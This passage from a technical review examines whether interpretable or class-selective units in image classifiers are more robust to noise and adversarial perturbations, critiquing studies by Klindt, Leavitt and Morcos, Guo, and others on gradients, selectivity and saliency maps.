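Klindt and colleagues report that the gradient norm is generally much lower at a direction's own preferred images than at those of another direction, unless the two directions are very similar. The paper gives the plain distance for this sensitivity analysis, and with that distance the result is evidence about the network. With the squared distance, which another appendix uses to map where on the set of images a feature is active, the result would follow from the definition alone, because a direction's own images are closer to it.

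However, this result may be weak evidence about interpretability. If every centroid serves once as a starting point and once as an end point, both sides of the comparison contain the same images, so differences in how sensitive the layer is to particular images should largely average out. The remaining difference then comes from e(x). At another direction's images, e(x) points roughly from one centroid to the other. K-means tends to separate centroids along combinations of units that vary a lot from image to image, and a layer is likely to have steep gradients along such combinations. At the direction's own images, e(x) points along the small deviation left within the cluster, and the layer may be less sensitive in that direction.

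To separate the two explanations, one could set v to the activity of a randomly chosen image instead of a centroid, then compare the gradient norm at that image's neighbours with the norm at distant images. If the norm were also lower at the neighbours, the layer's geometry would explain the effect without requiring a meaningful direction.

The gradient norm can also understate how easy it is to disturb the response near a centroid, because it measures only the slope along e(x), while an attack can use the layer's steepest direction. In the two-unit example, suppose the image differs from v by 0.1 in the second unit only, so that the gradient norm is 1. The linear estimate is then that a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the response by 0.1. But if the perturbation follows the gradient of the first unit, it changes that unit by 0.3 and increases the distance from 0.1 to 0.32. The response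 falls by 0.22, more than twice the estimate.

### The size of the correlation

Across directions, the interpretability index and the minimal gradient norm had a Spearman correlation of −0.18, so interpretability accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in the ranks of the gradient norms. If the data were roughly normally distributed, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen directions would have the smaller gradient about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relation.

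Klindt and colleagues call the correlation weak but significant and give a p-value below 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. A correlation of −0.18 needs about 500 independent data points to reach that value. With the 256 centroids of the main analysis, the p-value would be about 0.004. They may have counted both ends of all 256 lines, which would include each centroid twice and make the points not independent, or they may have used 512 clusters here. Either way, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence may be weaker than the published p-value suggests.

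A third factor, such as the plainness of the images, could easily produce a weak correlation. Five pictures of an aeroplane against a clear sky look much alike, so a direction that prefers them gets a high index. Flat areas of colour also leave most edge-detecting filters in early layers inactive, which could make the layer's Jacobian small at such images. Directions that prefer plain images would then have a high index and a small gradient even if interpretability had no influence on sensitivity. Comparing only directions whose preferred images have similar contrast would test this.

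### The noise test

In their second experiment, Klindt and colleagues used single neurons instead of centroids. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.1 to the images and recorded the largest absolute change in each neuron's response, a measure they took from Guo and colleagues. They compared this change with the interpretability index and with a score from the automated version of the human task. The responses of more interpretable neurons changed less on both comparisons, and both relationships were again weak but significant.

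The absolute change under noise depends on the scale of a neuron's responses, but the index doesn't. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues don't mention correcting for scale. Without a correction, neurons with small responses look robust, and the correlation may partly reflect a link between interpretability and response size.

Although the test records the largest change, it bears only on robustness to random noise, so the adversarial half of the hypothesis remains untested. For a linear response, the largest effect among a million random draws would be only about five times the typical effect, while an attack of the same length on a CIFAR-10 image would have 55 times the typical effect.

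Klindt and colleagues measured the gradients of centroids but the effect of noise on neurons. They concluded from the centroids' gradients that interpretable neurons should be robust, which assumes that neurons and centroids behave alike. Both experiments covered only one early layer, where features are mostly colours, edges and textures. Testing later layers would require a different index, because LPIPS agreed poorly with people there. Both results are correlations, and nobody made a direction more interpretable to see whether its gradient would shrink.

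Several slips make Klindt and colleagues' analysis hard to reconstruct. Their formula gives μ_b at α = 0, but they write that α = 0 corresponds to μ_a. When they compare the gradient norms, they label both the direction's own images and those of the other direction α = 0. For the correlation, they refer to panel D of a figure whose caption describes only panels A to C. They also don't define the "minimal" gradient norm, which is probably the lowest value along the line between two centroids but could be the lowest among several images.

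### Contrast and sparseness

The hypothesis assumes that meaningful directions are highly selective. Zimmermann and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with human data. They studied 767 units in nine networks and looked for properties of a unit's activity that predict how well people understand the unit.

They first considered local contrast. People might find it easier to see what a unit responds to if it is active at one clearly defined place in an image than if its activity is spread out. Within individual networks, the Spearman correlations between contrast and human accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. They then measured sparseness, both as the share of positions in a channel with no positive activity and as the share of images with no positive activity anywhere in the channel. A unit that is inactive for most images might detect one specific thing. Neither measure was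 strongly related to human accuracy.

These results count against the idea that units are interpretable because they respond rarely. They don't test the gradient hypothesis, since neither contrast nor sparseness measures how fast a response changes with the pixels.

In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues reported that units with a higher index are sparser, which appears to conflict with these findings. However, they measured sparseness as the average distance between a unit's preferred images on a two-dimensional map built from LPIPS similarities. The index is also an average of LPIPS similarities between preferred images, so the two measures were bound to be correlated.

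Zimmermann and colleagues tested about 84 units per network. With that many units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the correlation of −0.18 between interpretability and gradient norm would not have been significant in their study. It was significant for Klindt and colleagues because they had several times as many data points.

### Better measures and later papers

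*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a more accurate automatic measure. A program compares two new images with both the strongly and the weakly activating examples, then converts the differences in similarity into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such tasks. Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 with DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgements, but only about 0.5 with LPIPS. The limited number of human answers capped the attainable correlation at about 0.82.

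The score also correctly predicted how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. In each of two networks, new participants did best on the 42 units predicted to be easiest, worst on the 42 predicted to be hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

Because LPIPS is a weak measure, the true correlation between interpretability and gradients could be stronger than the measured −0.18, or there could be none. Errors in a measure usually weaken a correlation. If the index correlates with human understanding at 0.5 and its errors are unrelated to gradients, the underlying correlation would be about −0.36. But at 0.5, three quarters of the variance in the index is unrelated to human understanding, and that part could account for the whole correlation with gradients. Repeating the analysis with the newer score would show which is the case.

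The newer score also gives only mixed support to the claim that directions are more interpretable than units. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the original units already averaged 0.91, and sparse autoencoders did not clearly improve on that. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, they raised the average from 0.85 to as much as 0.92. The 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues examined how the score relates to accuracy, depth and width across 835 networks, but its main experiments did not include gradients or noise.

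Klindt's later work focuses on superposition instead of robustness. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that combinations of neurons can be more interpretable than single ones, but doesn't return to the gradient or noise tests. It also concludes that scores based on comparing items in pairs are insufficient because similarity depends on context, a problem that applies to the original index. For example, "apple" is closer to "orange" in a list of fruits and closer to "android" in a list of operating systems. The abstract of *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how to recover interpretable features from overlapping ones and doesn't mention robustness.

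### Evidence from other networks

No one appears to have published a replication of the gradient correlation. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that models built on monosemantic features, each with a single consistent meaning, do better under input noise than models with polysemantic ones. It compares whole models, so it doesn't establish whether the more interpretable units within a network are also more stable.

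An earlier experiment on single units found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a ResNet-152 with PGD and recorded how much each unit's active region (the places with the top 5 per cent of its responses) changed. They measured interpretability by how well the active regions overlapped with labelled concepts such as colours, parts and objects. The units that the attack changed most were more interpretable than randomly chosen units. The difference was significant in most comparisons and clearest in the deeper layers.

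The attack targeted the classifier's answer rather than any particular unit, so it would mainly change the units that later layers use to tell classes apart. These may well be the units that match nameable objects. When Xu and colleagues made the classifier label a table lamp as a studio couch, units for lamps became less active and units for sofas more active. A unit can change a lot in such an attack because it affects the answer, even if it is no easier to disturb than other units. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking each unit separately.

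The measure of interpretability is also open to question, because Xu and colleagues averaged each unit's overlap over all concepts. With 1,000 concepts, a unit with an overlap of 0.3 with one concept and none with the rest scores 0.0003. A unit with an overlap of 0.01 with each of 100 concepts scores 0.001, although people would probably find it harder to understand. Some of the sensitive units that scored as interpretable may therefore respond a little to many concepts.

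## Are class-selective units harder to disturb?

Klindt and colleagues expected meaningful directions to be robust partly because they assumed these directions are selective. Selectivity is easier to manipulate than interpretability because it has a formula, the class selectivity index, whose value training can raise or lower. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks this way and found that those with more selective units were more robust to attacks but less robust to common corruptions. They tested whole networks and averaged over all images, so their results are weaker evidence about a selective unit at its preferred inputs.

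### Training for more or less selectivity

Many earlier studies deleted units from a trained network and watched what happened to its accuracy. This only reveals how much a finished network relies on the units it has, not whether it needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added the index to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity index)

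A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α discourages it. The selectivity index is averaged within each layer and then across layers, so that deep layers, which have more units, don't dominate. The output layer is left out because its units have to be class-selective.

The robustness experiments used a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies each of the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-20 from different random seeds, and five copies of the ResNet-50.

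Without the extra term, the ResNet-18 had a mean index of 0.35 and classified 51.6 per cent of unperturbed test images correctly. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 per cent at α = 5. Ordinary training thus produces more selectivity than these networks need to reach the same accuracy. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) likewise observes that common techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation reduce selectivity without reducing performance.

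A network could remain selective despite the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest possible selectivity index. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed.

### Common corruptions

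Lower selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. The ResNet-18's accuracy, averaged over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, rose from 13.5 per cent without the extra term to 17 per cent at α = −2. Its accuracy improved for all 15 types, the ResNet-50's for 14 of the 15, and the ResNet-20's for 14 of the 19 types in the CIFAR-10 version of the test.

Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gain. With the penalty, the ResNet-18 kept at least 32 per cent of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with about 26 per cent without it. These shares are rough, because the corrupted test set contains different photographs from the clean one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also corrected for clean accuracy in a shorter workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, this time separately for each type of corruption.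 Lower selectivity still helped with 12 of the 15 types on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of the 19 on CIFAR-10.

The evidence that higher selectivity reduces robustness is weaker. In the ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images stayed roughly constant up to α = 1 and then declined. But the most selective networks no longer looked worse when this accuracy was divided by their accuracy on clean images. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect, since those networks were already much less accurate on clean images.

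They also tested whether making a network more robust changes its selectivity, using AugMix, which trains the network on random mixtures of altered images. AugMix lowered the units' mean selectivity by about as much as a penalty with α between −0.1 and −0.2.

### Attacks with very small steps

Under FGSM and PGD attacks the order reversed, and the networks with more selective units kept more of their accuracy. (One sentence in the paper gives this order backwards, but its abstract, headings and discussion all match the order given here.) For the smallest perturbations, differences in clean accuracy hid the effect. The two most selective versions of the ResNet-20 didn't follow the pattern, probably because the selectivity term had already damaged them.

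The PGD attack was much weaker than its stated budget suggests. Leavitt and Morcos allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, or 0.063, but used steps of 0.0001. An attack that starts at the original image needs about 627 such steps to reach the limit. They state 40 steps for an analysis of how attacks alter a layer's responses, and the workshop paper used 25. Forty steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.004, about 1/255, so the number of steps set the size of the perturbation, not the budget. Leavitt and Morcos accordingly plot accuracy against the number of steps.

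Perturbations of 1/255 are still a real test, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that AutoAttack could reduce an ordinary ImageNet network to zero accuracy with perturbations that small. But the PGD results don't show what happens under perturbations sixteen times as large. The FGSM attacks could make larger perturbations, though a single step often misses the worst one.

Small gradients might also have misled both attacks, a problem called gradient masking. Leavitt and Morcos tested for it by computing perturbations on networks trained without the selectivity term and applying them to networks trained with it. Once the perturbations were strong enough, the highly selective networks again did better than the less selective ones. They conclude, with suitable caution, that masking doesn't fully account for the difference. A perturbation designed for one network is rarely the worst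 one for another, so the test can't measure how robust the selective networks are. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would be more informative.

PGD training raised selectivity, and more attack steps during training raised it further. It also left some units dead, meaning they never responded to anything. Dead units have a selectivity index of 0, so the increase became clear only after Leavitt and Morcos removed them from the average.

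Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each had similar accuracy on 2,957 of these pictures at every value of α.

### The Jacobian of the whole network

To explain the resistance to attacks, Leavitt and Morcos measured the L2 norm of the Jacobian of the network's outputs. The norm shrank as selectivity rose in all three networks, so a small change to the image changed the outputs less when the network was more selective.

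However, the norm of the Jacobian depends on the scale of the class scores, which doesn't affect the predicted labels. Training for high selectivity lowers accuracy, and a less accurate network may well learn smaller differences between its class scores. That would shrink the Jacobian without making the labels harder to change. Dividing each margin by the norm of its gradient would settle whether this happens. Accuracy under attack is better evidence of robustness because it is measured from the predicted labels.

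### Gradients of single units

Leavitt and Morcos also computed the L2 norm of each unit's input gradient for every test image. From these norms they derived:

- μ_u, the mean norm for unit u across images
- σ_u, the standard deviation of the norm across images
- σ_u / μ_u, the coefficient of variation of the unit
- the standard deviation of μ_u across the units of a layer, divided by its mean, which is the coefficient of variation of the layer

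Units in highly selective networks had smaller gradients on average. Their gradients also varied more, both from image to image and from unit to unit, although the increase in variation between units was less consistent in the later layers of the ResNet-18.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that variation in a unit's gradient norm across images protects the network. If every unit is about equally easy to disturb at every image, an attacker has more units to work with, whereas a unit tuned to a few images is hard to disturb at the others. But the smaller mean gradient norm alone may explain the result. To first order, the average change that an attack can cause in a unit is the size of the perturbation times the mean gradient norm, however much the norm varies.

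The mean norm also depends on the scale of a unit's responses, whereas the selectivity index doesn't. Scale cancels out in the coefficient of variation of a single unit, but it affects the coefficient for a layer if training rescales some units more than others.

We can learn almost nothing from these averages about the size of the gradient on a unit's preferred inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, only one test image in 200 belongs to a unit's best class. Even if the gradient were ten times as large on those images as on all the others, the unit's mean gradient norm would rise by 4.5 per cent.

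The comparison is also between networks rather than units. Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of all units at once and don't report whether the more selective units within a network have smaller gradients.

### Could silent units explain the variation?

A ReLU neuron has zero gradient when it is inactive, which could explain both findings. This explanation is an inference that Leavitt and Morcos did not test. Suppose a unit is active for a fraction p of the images and has gradient norm g when active. Its mean gradient norm is then pg, and the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p).

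| Share of images with a response | Mean norm | Coefficient of variation | Norm at preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | g | 0 | g |
| 80% | 0.8g | 0.5 | g |
| 50% | 0.5g | 1 | g |
| 10% | 0.1g | 3 | g |
| 1% | 0.01g | 9.9 | g |

If training for selectivity only made units inactive more often, the mean gradient would shrink and the variation would grow, as they did in the experiment, but the units would be as easy to disturb at their preferred inputs as before.

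Complete silence can't be the full explanation, though. In the earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos checked whether units achieved a high index by being silent for most images. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen, most units in the ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 still responded to at least 80 per cent of the images. For these units, silence contributes a coefficient of at most 0.5 under the formula.

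A unit in these networks is a channel averaged over all positions, so it counts as active even if its pattern matches at only one position and the rest are silent. For example, a channel might have 64 positions, of which 60 are active in images of its best class and 3 in any other image, with the same response at every active position. The channel is never completely silent, and its selectivity index is (60 − 3)/(60 + 3), or 0.90. If the positions depend on separate pixels and have equally long gradients, the norm of the channel's gradient grows with the square root of the number of active positions. The norm is then about 4.5 times as large for the best class as for the others, so this highly selective unit is easiest to disturb on images of its best class.

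Leavitt and Morcos computed a gradient norm for every unit and image. Comparing each unit's norms on images of its best class with its norms on other images would be an easy way to check whether real units behave like this.

### Is there a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness?

Leavitt and Morcos use dimensionality to explain why selectivity has opposite effects on robustness to corruptions and to attacks. They counted the principal components needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in a layer's responses. Less selective networks needed more components in the first nine layers of the ResNet-18 and throughout the ResNet-20. They then did the same for the difference between the responses to perturbed and unperturbed images. This difference also spanned more dimensions in less selective networks, and in early layers it spanned more dimensions for attacks than for corruptions.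 In their view, a representation spread over many units dilutes a random disturbance but gives an attacker more dimensions to exploit.

The comparison between attacks and corruptions may partly reflect how each is made. An attack computes a new pattern for every image, while a corruption such as added brightness changes all images in much the same way. Principal components describe variation around an average, so a corruption that shifted a layer's responses by the same amount for every image would have no dimensions, however much damage it did. The comparison between networks under the same perturbation avoids this problem.

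Selectivity may trade one kind of robustness for the other, but not always. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD examples. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.1 to 37.2 per cent under PGD at 8/255, and from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent under the most severe Gaussian noise. Adversarial training also made units more selective in Leavitt and Morcos's networks, so high selectivity probably doesn't rule out robustness to noise, and how a network becomes selective seems to matter.

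### Units that move when the classifier is attacked

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied which units an attack disturbs. They define a unit's sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its responses to an image and to the attacked version. As in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attack is designed to change the classifier's answer, so a unit can score highly because disturbing it helps change that answer.

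In the last layer before the class scores, sensitive units also tended to be important. Zhang and colleagues measured importance as the unit's response to the attacked image, multiplied by its weight for the class that the attacker wanted. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and importance ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across classes and averaged 0.43. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a unit whose response increases greatly under attack will score highly on both measures.

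In a second test, Zhang and colleagues weakened the responses of the most sensitive tenth of the units. When they multiplied these responses by 0.95, the network was more robust than one in which they had weakened randomly chosen other units, and about as accurate. At about 0.7, it couldn't classify even clean images, while the comparison network still could. They conclude that sensitive units carry much of the information about classes. But they didn't correct their measure of sensitivity for scale, so the most sensitive units may simply be those with the largest responses, and shrinking large responses removes more of the signal.

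The most sensitive units in early layers were largely the same whichever class the attacker targeted, but in late layers they differed from class to class. This would be expected if attacks on late layers work through class-selective units, by raising the activation of those that favour the target class. Such units would then be among the easiest to disturb, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure selectivity.

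Stabilising the sensitive units made a network slightly more robust. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary adversarial training for changes in the most sensitive tenth of the units in the later layers. Accuracy under PGD rose from 37.4 to 39.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 11.4 to 13.0 per cent on 200 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, penalising a random tenth of the units gave 35.5 per cent, and penalising all of them gave 37.9. Two attacks that don't rely on the network's gradients also succeeded less often, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the improvement. This is some evidence that steadier units make a classifier more robust, but the gain is small compared with that from adversarial training itself.

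*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses "sensitivity" in a third sense, to mean the smallest change in a neuron's output that makes the network misclassify an image. This measures how much the later layers depend on the neuron, rather than how easily changes to the pixels alter its output, so a neuron may be sensitive in one sense and not in the other.

### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

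Guo and colleagues measured each unit's adversarial sensitivity, the largest change that a perturbation of a given length can cause in it. They attacked each unit separately, so the measure doesn't depend on whether the classifier uses the unit. They compared 21 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex to units in the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50, with and without adversarial training.

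Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of the sites. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, added a linear layer that predicted the activity at each site, and computed perturbations meant to change the predicted activity as much as possible. They then showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures for a tenth of a second each and counted the spikes. They retrained the model on the results and repeated the procedure over six days. Perturbations of length 1 changed the activity 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second. A better model might produce more effective perturbations, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

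The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the normally trained network. Units in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and in a wider network trained the same way were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sensitivities measured in the brain are lower bounds, so better attacks on it could only widen that gap. Every site reacted more strongly as the perturbations grew from length 1 to length 10. At length 1, human viewers judging whether two pictures were identical were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

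The same method showed that small perturbations can override a site's preferences. A perturbation with an average length of 4.0 made pictures from non-preferred categories as effective as those from preferred categories, and a length of about 2.5 was enough for one example site. Guo and colleagues conclude that the selectivity of a single neuron "is not a locally stable functional property".

The class selectivity index doesn't measure how easily small changes to an image alter a unit's response, because it compares average responses to ordinary images. A unit with a mean response of 3 to its best class and 1 to the rest has an index of 0.5. If an attacker perturbs every image from the other classes until the unit responds with 3, the index on the new set is zero, though most of the images look almost the same. A unit's selectivity is therefore relative to the set of images used to measure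 it.

None of this shows that the sites are unstable at the pictures they prefer, because the attacks on category preference began with pictures the sites responded to least. The general measure of sensitivity doesn't show it either, because it averages over images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, few of which any given unit prefers. Guo and colleagues also found that attacks on artificial units could usually raise the response more than they could lower it. The units they tested can't respond below zero, so an attack can lower a response by at most its current value, while nothing comparable limits how far it can rise. Their measure therefore mainly captures false activation. A test of stability at preferred inputs would start from the images each unit responds to most and try to suppress its response.

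### A perturbation that starts from a preferred image

One such starting point comes from *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), which studies models that predict human brain activity from pictures. Each model combines the responses of one layer of a trained network, using fixed weights, to predict the activity of a voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan. Each predicted voxel therefore corresponds to a direction in that layer. The voxels came from three regions known to respond preferentially to faces, bodies and places, so these directions are selective and people can say what they respond to.

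McNeal and Ratan Murty used 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to predict brain scans from four people who had seen the same 1,000 pictures. The ordinary networks were about equally accurate, but tiny perturbations disrupted all of their predictions. In one example, a model based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, predicted that the brain's face region would respond strongly to a picture of a face. A barely visible perturbation pushed the prediction far outside its usual range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. A direction can therefore be selective and easy to interpret, yet unstable at an image that gives it a strong response.

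This is a single illustration, and the averages that McNeal and Ratan Murty report don't separate preferred images from others. Their method may also make the directions fragile, because each one assigns a weight to every unit at every position in the layer, and many tiny changes can add up. The directions that a network uses for its own classification might be less fragile.

The models built on adversarially trained networks needed much larger perturbations for the same effect, and those perturbations also worked better on other models. Perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face region made parts of the image look more like a face, and those that lowered it made facial features less prominent. For the models built on ordinary networks, the perturbations needed were too small to change what the picture seemed to show. McNeal and Ratan Murty see this as a sign that the robust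 models are closer to the brain. However, they tested the perturbations only on models, and the macaque recordings are a reason for caution because real neurons also reacted to changes that people could hardly see.

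## Do robust classifiers become easier to interpret, and interpretable ones more robust?

Attacks on robust networks often produce changes that people can recognise, such as the face-like patterns that McNeal and Ratan Murty observed. Many researchers take this as a sign that robust networks are more interpretable, and some have tried to make networks robust by making them interpretable. They use the word for three different properties:

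- A gradient map is image-like if the input gradient, drawn as a picture, shows the object's outline instead of noise.
- A gradient map is faithful if the pixels with large gradients are the ones the network relies on.
- A unit is interpretable, as in the earlier sections, if people can tell what it responds to.

A map can be image-like without being faithful to the classifier. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. Klindt and colleagues' hypothesis is about what a single unit responds to, which neither image-like nor faithful maps show.

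A gradient's direction determines what the map looks like, and its norm measures how strongly a small change in the input can affect the output. Training usually changes both, so it is often unclear which change made a network robust.

### Image-like gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss and found that in adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other features that people notice. The contrast with ordinary networks grows when a picture is changed over many steps along the gradient of a class score. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe the results in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* An ordinary network produces a grainy version of the original picture, while an adversarially trained one produces a picture that resembles the target class. They named this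 property perceptually aligned gradients and also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to get it.

Networks can have image-like gradients without being very robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports such gradients in networks adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget. These networks were not highly robust, and they were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unperturbed images. Image-like gradients are therefore a poor guide to how large an attack a network can withstand.

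### Alignment and distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a partial explanation. They measure how well a gradient matches the image itself. For the margin g(x) between the predicted class and its closest rival, this alignment is

|x · ∇g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

which equals the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between image and gradient, ignoring the sign. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), doubling every pixel value doubles every class score. It follows that x · ∇g(x) = g(x), so the alignment is the margin divided by its gradient norm. That is the linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

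Suppose an image has length 25, a margin of 10 and a margin gradient with an L2 norm of 20. The estimated distance is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.02. If training lowers the norm to 5 and leaves the margin unchanged, the distance rises to 2 and the cosine to 0.08. In such a network, shrinking the gradient relative to the margin is the same as aligning it better with the image, so the protection can't be credited to one rather than the other.

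Real networks have bias terms, which loosen the connection. If they contribute β to the margin, the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by up to |β|/‖∇g‖. Also, the map people look at is usually the gradient of one class score, not of the margin. Etmann and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to the bound, equal to the length of the image times the distance between the two gradients after both are scaled to length 1. If the gradients are perpendicular, this term is 35 in the example, far more than the distance being bounded, so the bound is useless.

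To test whether the relation holds in practice, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of the double-backpropagation penalty and trained 16 small networks on handwritten digits. They ran three attacks on 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the digits, it also rose but eventually levelled off. The penalty acts only on the norm of the loss gradient, so reducing the norm was enough to improve the direction.

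However, high alignment doesn't guarantee that a map looks like an image. If an image's pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a blank map with the same positive value everywhere has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the image. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how one shifts and scales the pixel values.

### Changes that natural images never show

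Most possible images look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin region of pixel space, called the data manifold. A slight turn of a dog's head keeps a photograph within this region, but most small changes, such as adding the faint checkered pattern from the earlier dog unit example, move it outside. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute image-like gradients to robustness against changes that move an image off the manifold.

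They split the gradient of a class probability f into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. For very small Gaussian noise, the off-manifold share of the squared change in the output is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Suppose the part of the input gradient along the manifold has length 3 and the part perpendicular to it has length 4. The off-manifold share of the squared norm is then 16/25, or 64 per cent. If training reduces the off-manifold part to 1, its share falls to 10 per cent and the norm of the whole gradient falls from 5 to 3.2. The gradient also turns towards the manifold, and changes along the manifold look natural to people.

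A penalty on the gradient norm applies equally in all directions, so it isn't obvious why training should remove mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss counteracts the penalty only along the manifold. The network has to respond to some changes along the manifold, because these turn members of one class into members of another, but it can ignore all other changes without increasing the classification loss. They have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

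The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, was used to estimate the manifold. With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As training put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity at first fell steadily while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed. At higher weights both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

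Srinivas and colleagues then measured how image-like the gradients were by comparing them with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. From this model they computed the direction in which an image becomes more probable for its class. The LPIPS similarity between this direction and the classifier's gradient rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and declined in the networks that had become insensitive to everything. This decline suggests that the gradient's norm and direction are separate to some extent. The most heavily regularised networks responded least to small changes, which implies that they had the smallest gradients, yet their gradient maps were less image-like than those of moderately robust networks.

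In one experiment on faithfulness, they added the letter "A", which carries no information about the class, to pictures of handwritten digits, then put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

The theory also predicts that a faithful map will sometimes not be image-like. An ideal classifier's gradients lie only in the parts of an image that carry information about the class. With many varied classes, the background is informative too, as the black of a deep-space photograph would be. The ideal classifier's gradient would then cover the whole picture instead of outlining one object.

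### Why adversarial training makes the maps sparse

The maps of adversarially trained networks are also often sparse, with most entries close to zero. The usual explanation is that training against L-infinity attacks penalises, to first order, the L1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse solutions. Suppose the classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.5 in another, and a linear classifier needs weights that separate them by 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first pixel and have L1 and L2 norms of 1. Using both pixels, with weights (0.8, 0.4), raises the L1 norm to 1.2 but lowers the L2 norm to 0.89. An L1 penalty is therefore smaller for the sparse weights, while an L2 penalty is smaller for the spread-out ones.

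In 2024, Gong, Dou and Farnia applied this in *Structured gradient-based interpretations via norm-regularized adversarial training*. They replaced adversarial training's fixed limit on perturbation size with a penalty on that size, chosen to give the gradient a desired structure. Changing the penalty on the perturbation changes the resulting penalty on the gradient. In Finlay and Oberman's version, for example, if the loss is linear near the image, penalizing the perturbation's squared L-infinity norm amounts to penalizing the gradient's squared L1 norm.

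Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of the argument that doesn't assume a linear loss. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer that separate two classes. The amount of data and the width of the network grow without limit, while the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. Under these conditions, some sequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

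average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f)

where the complexity is essentially the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of the two strengths. Many classifiers may fit the data equally well, and training against weak L-infinity attacks selects one whose gradients have a small L1 norm.

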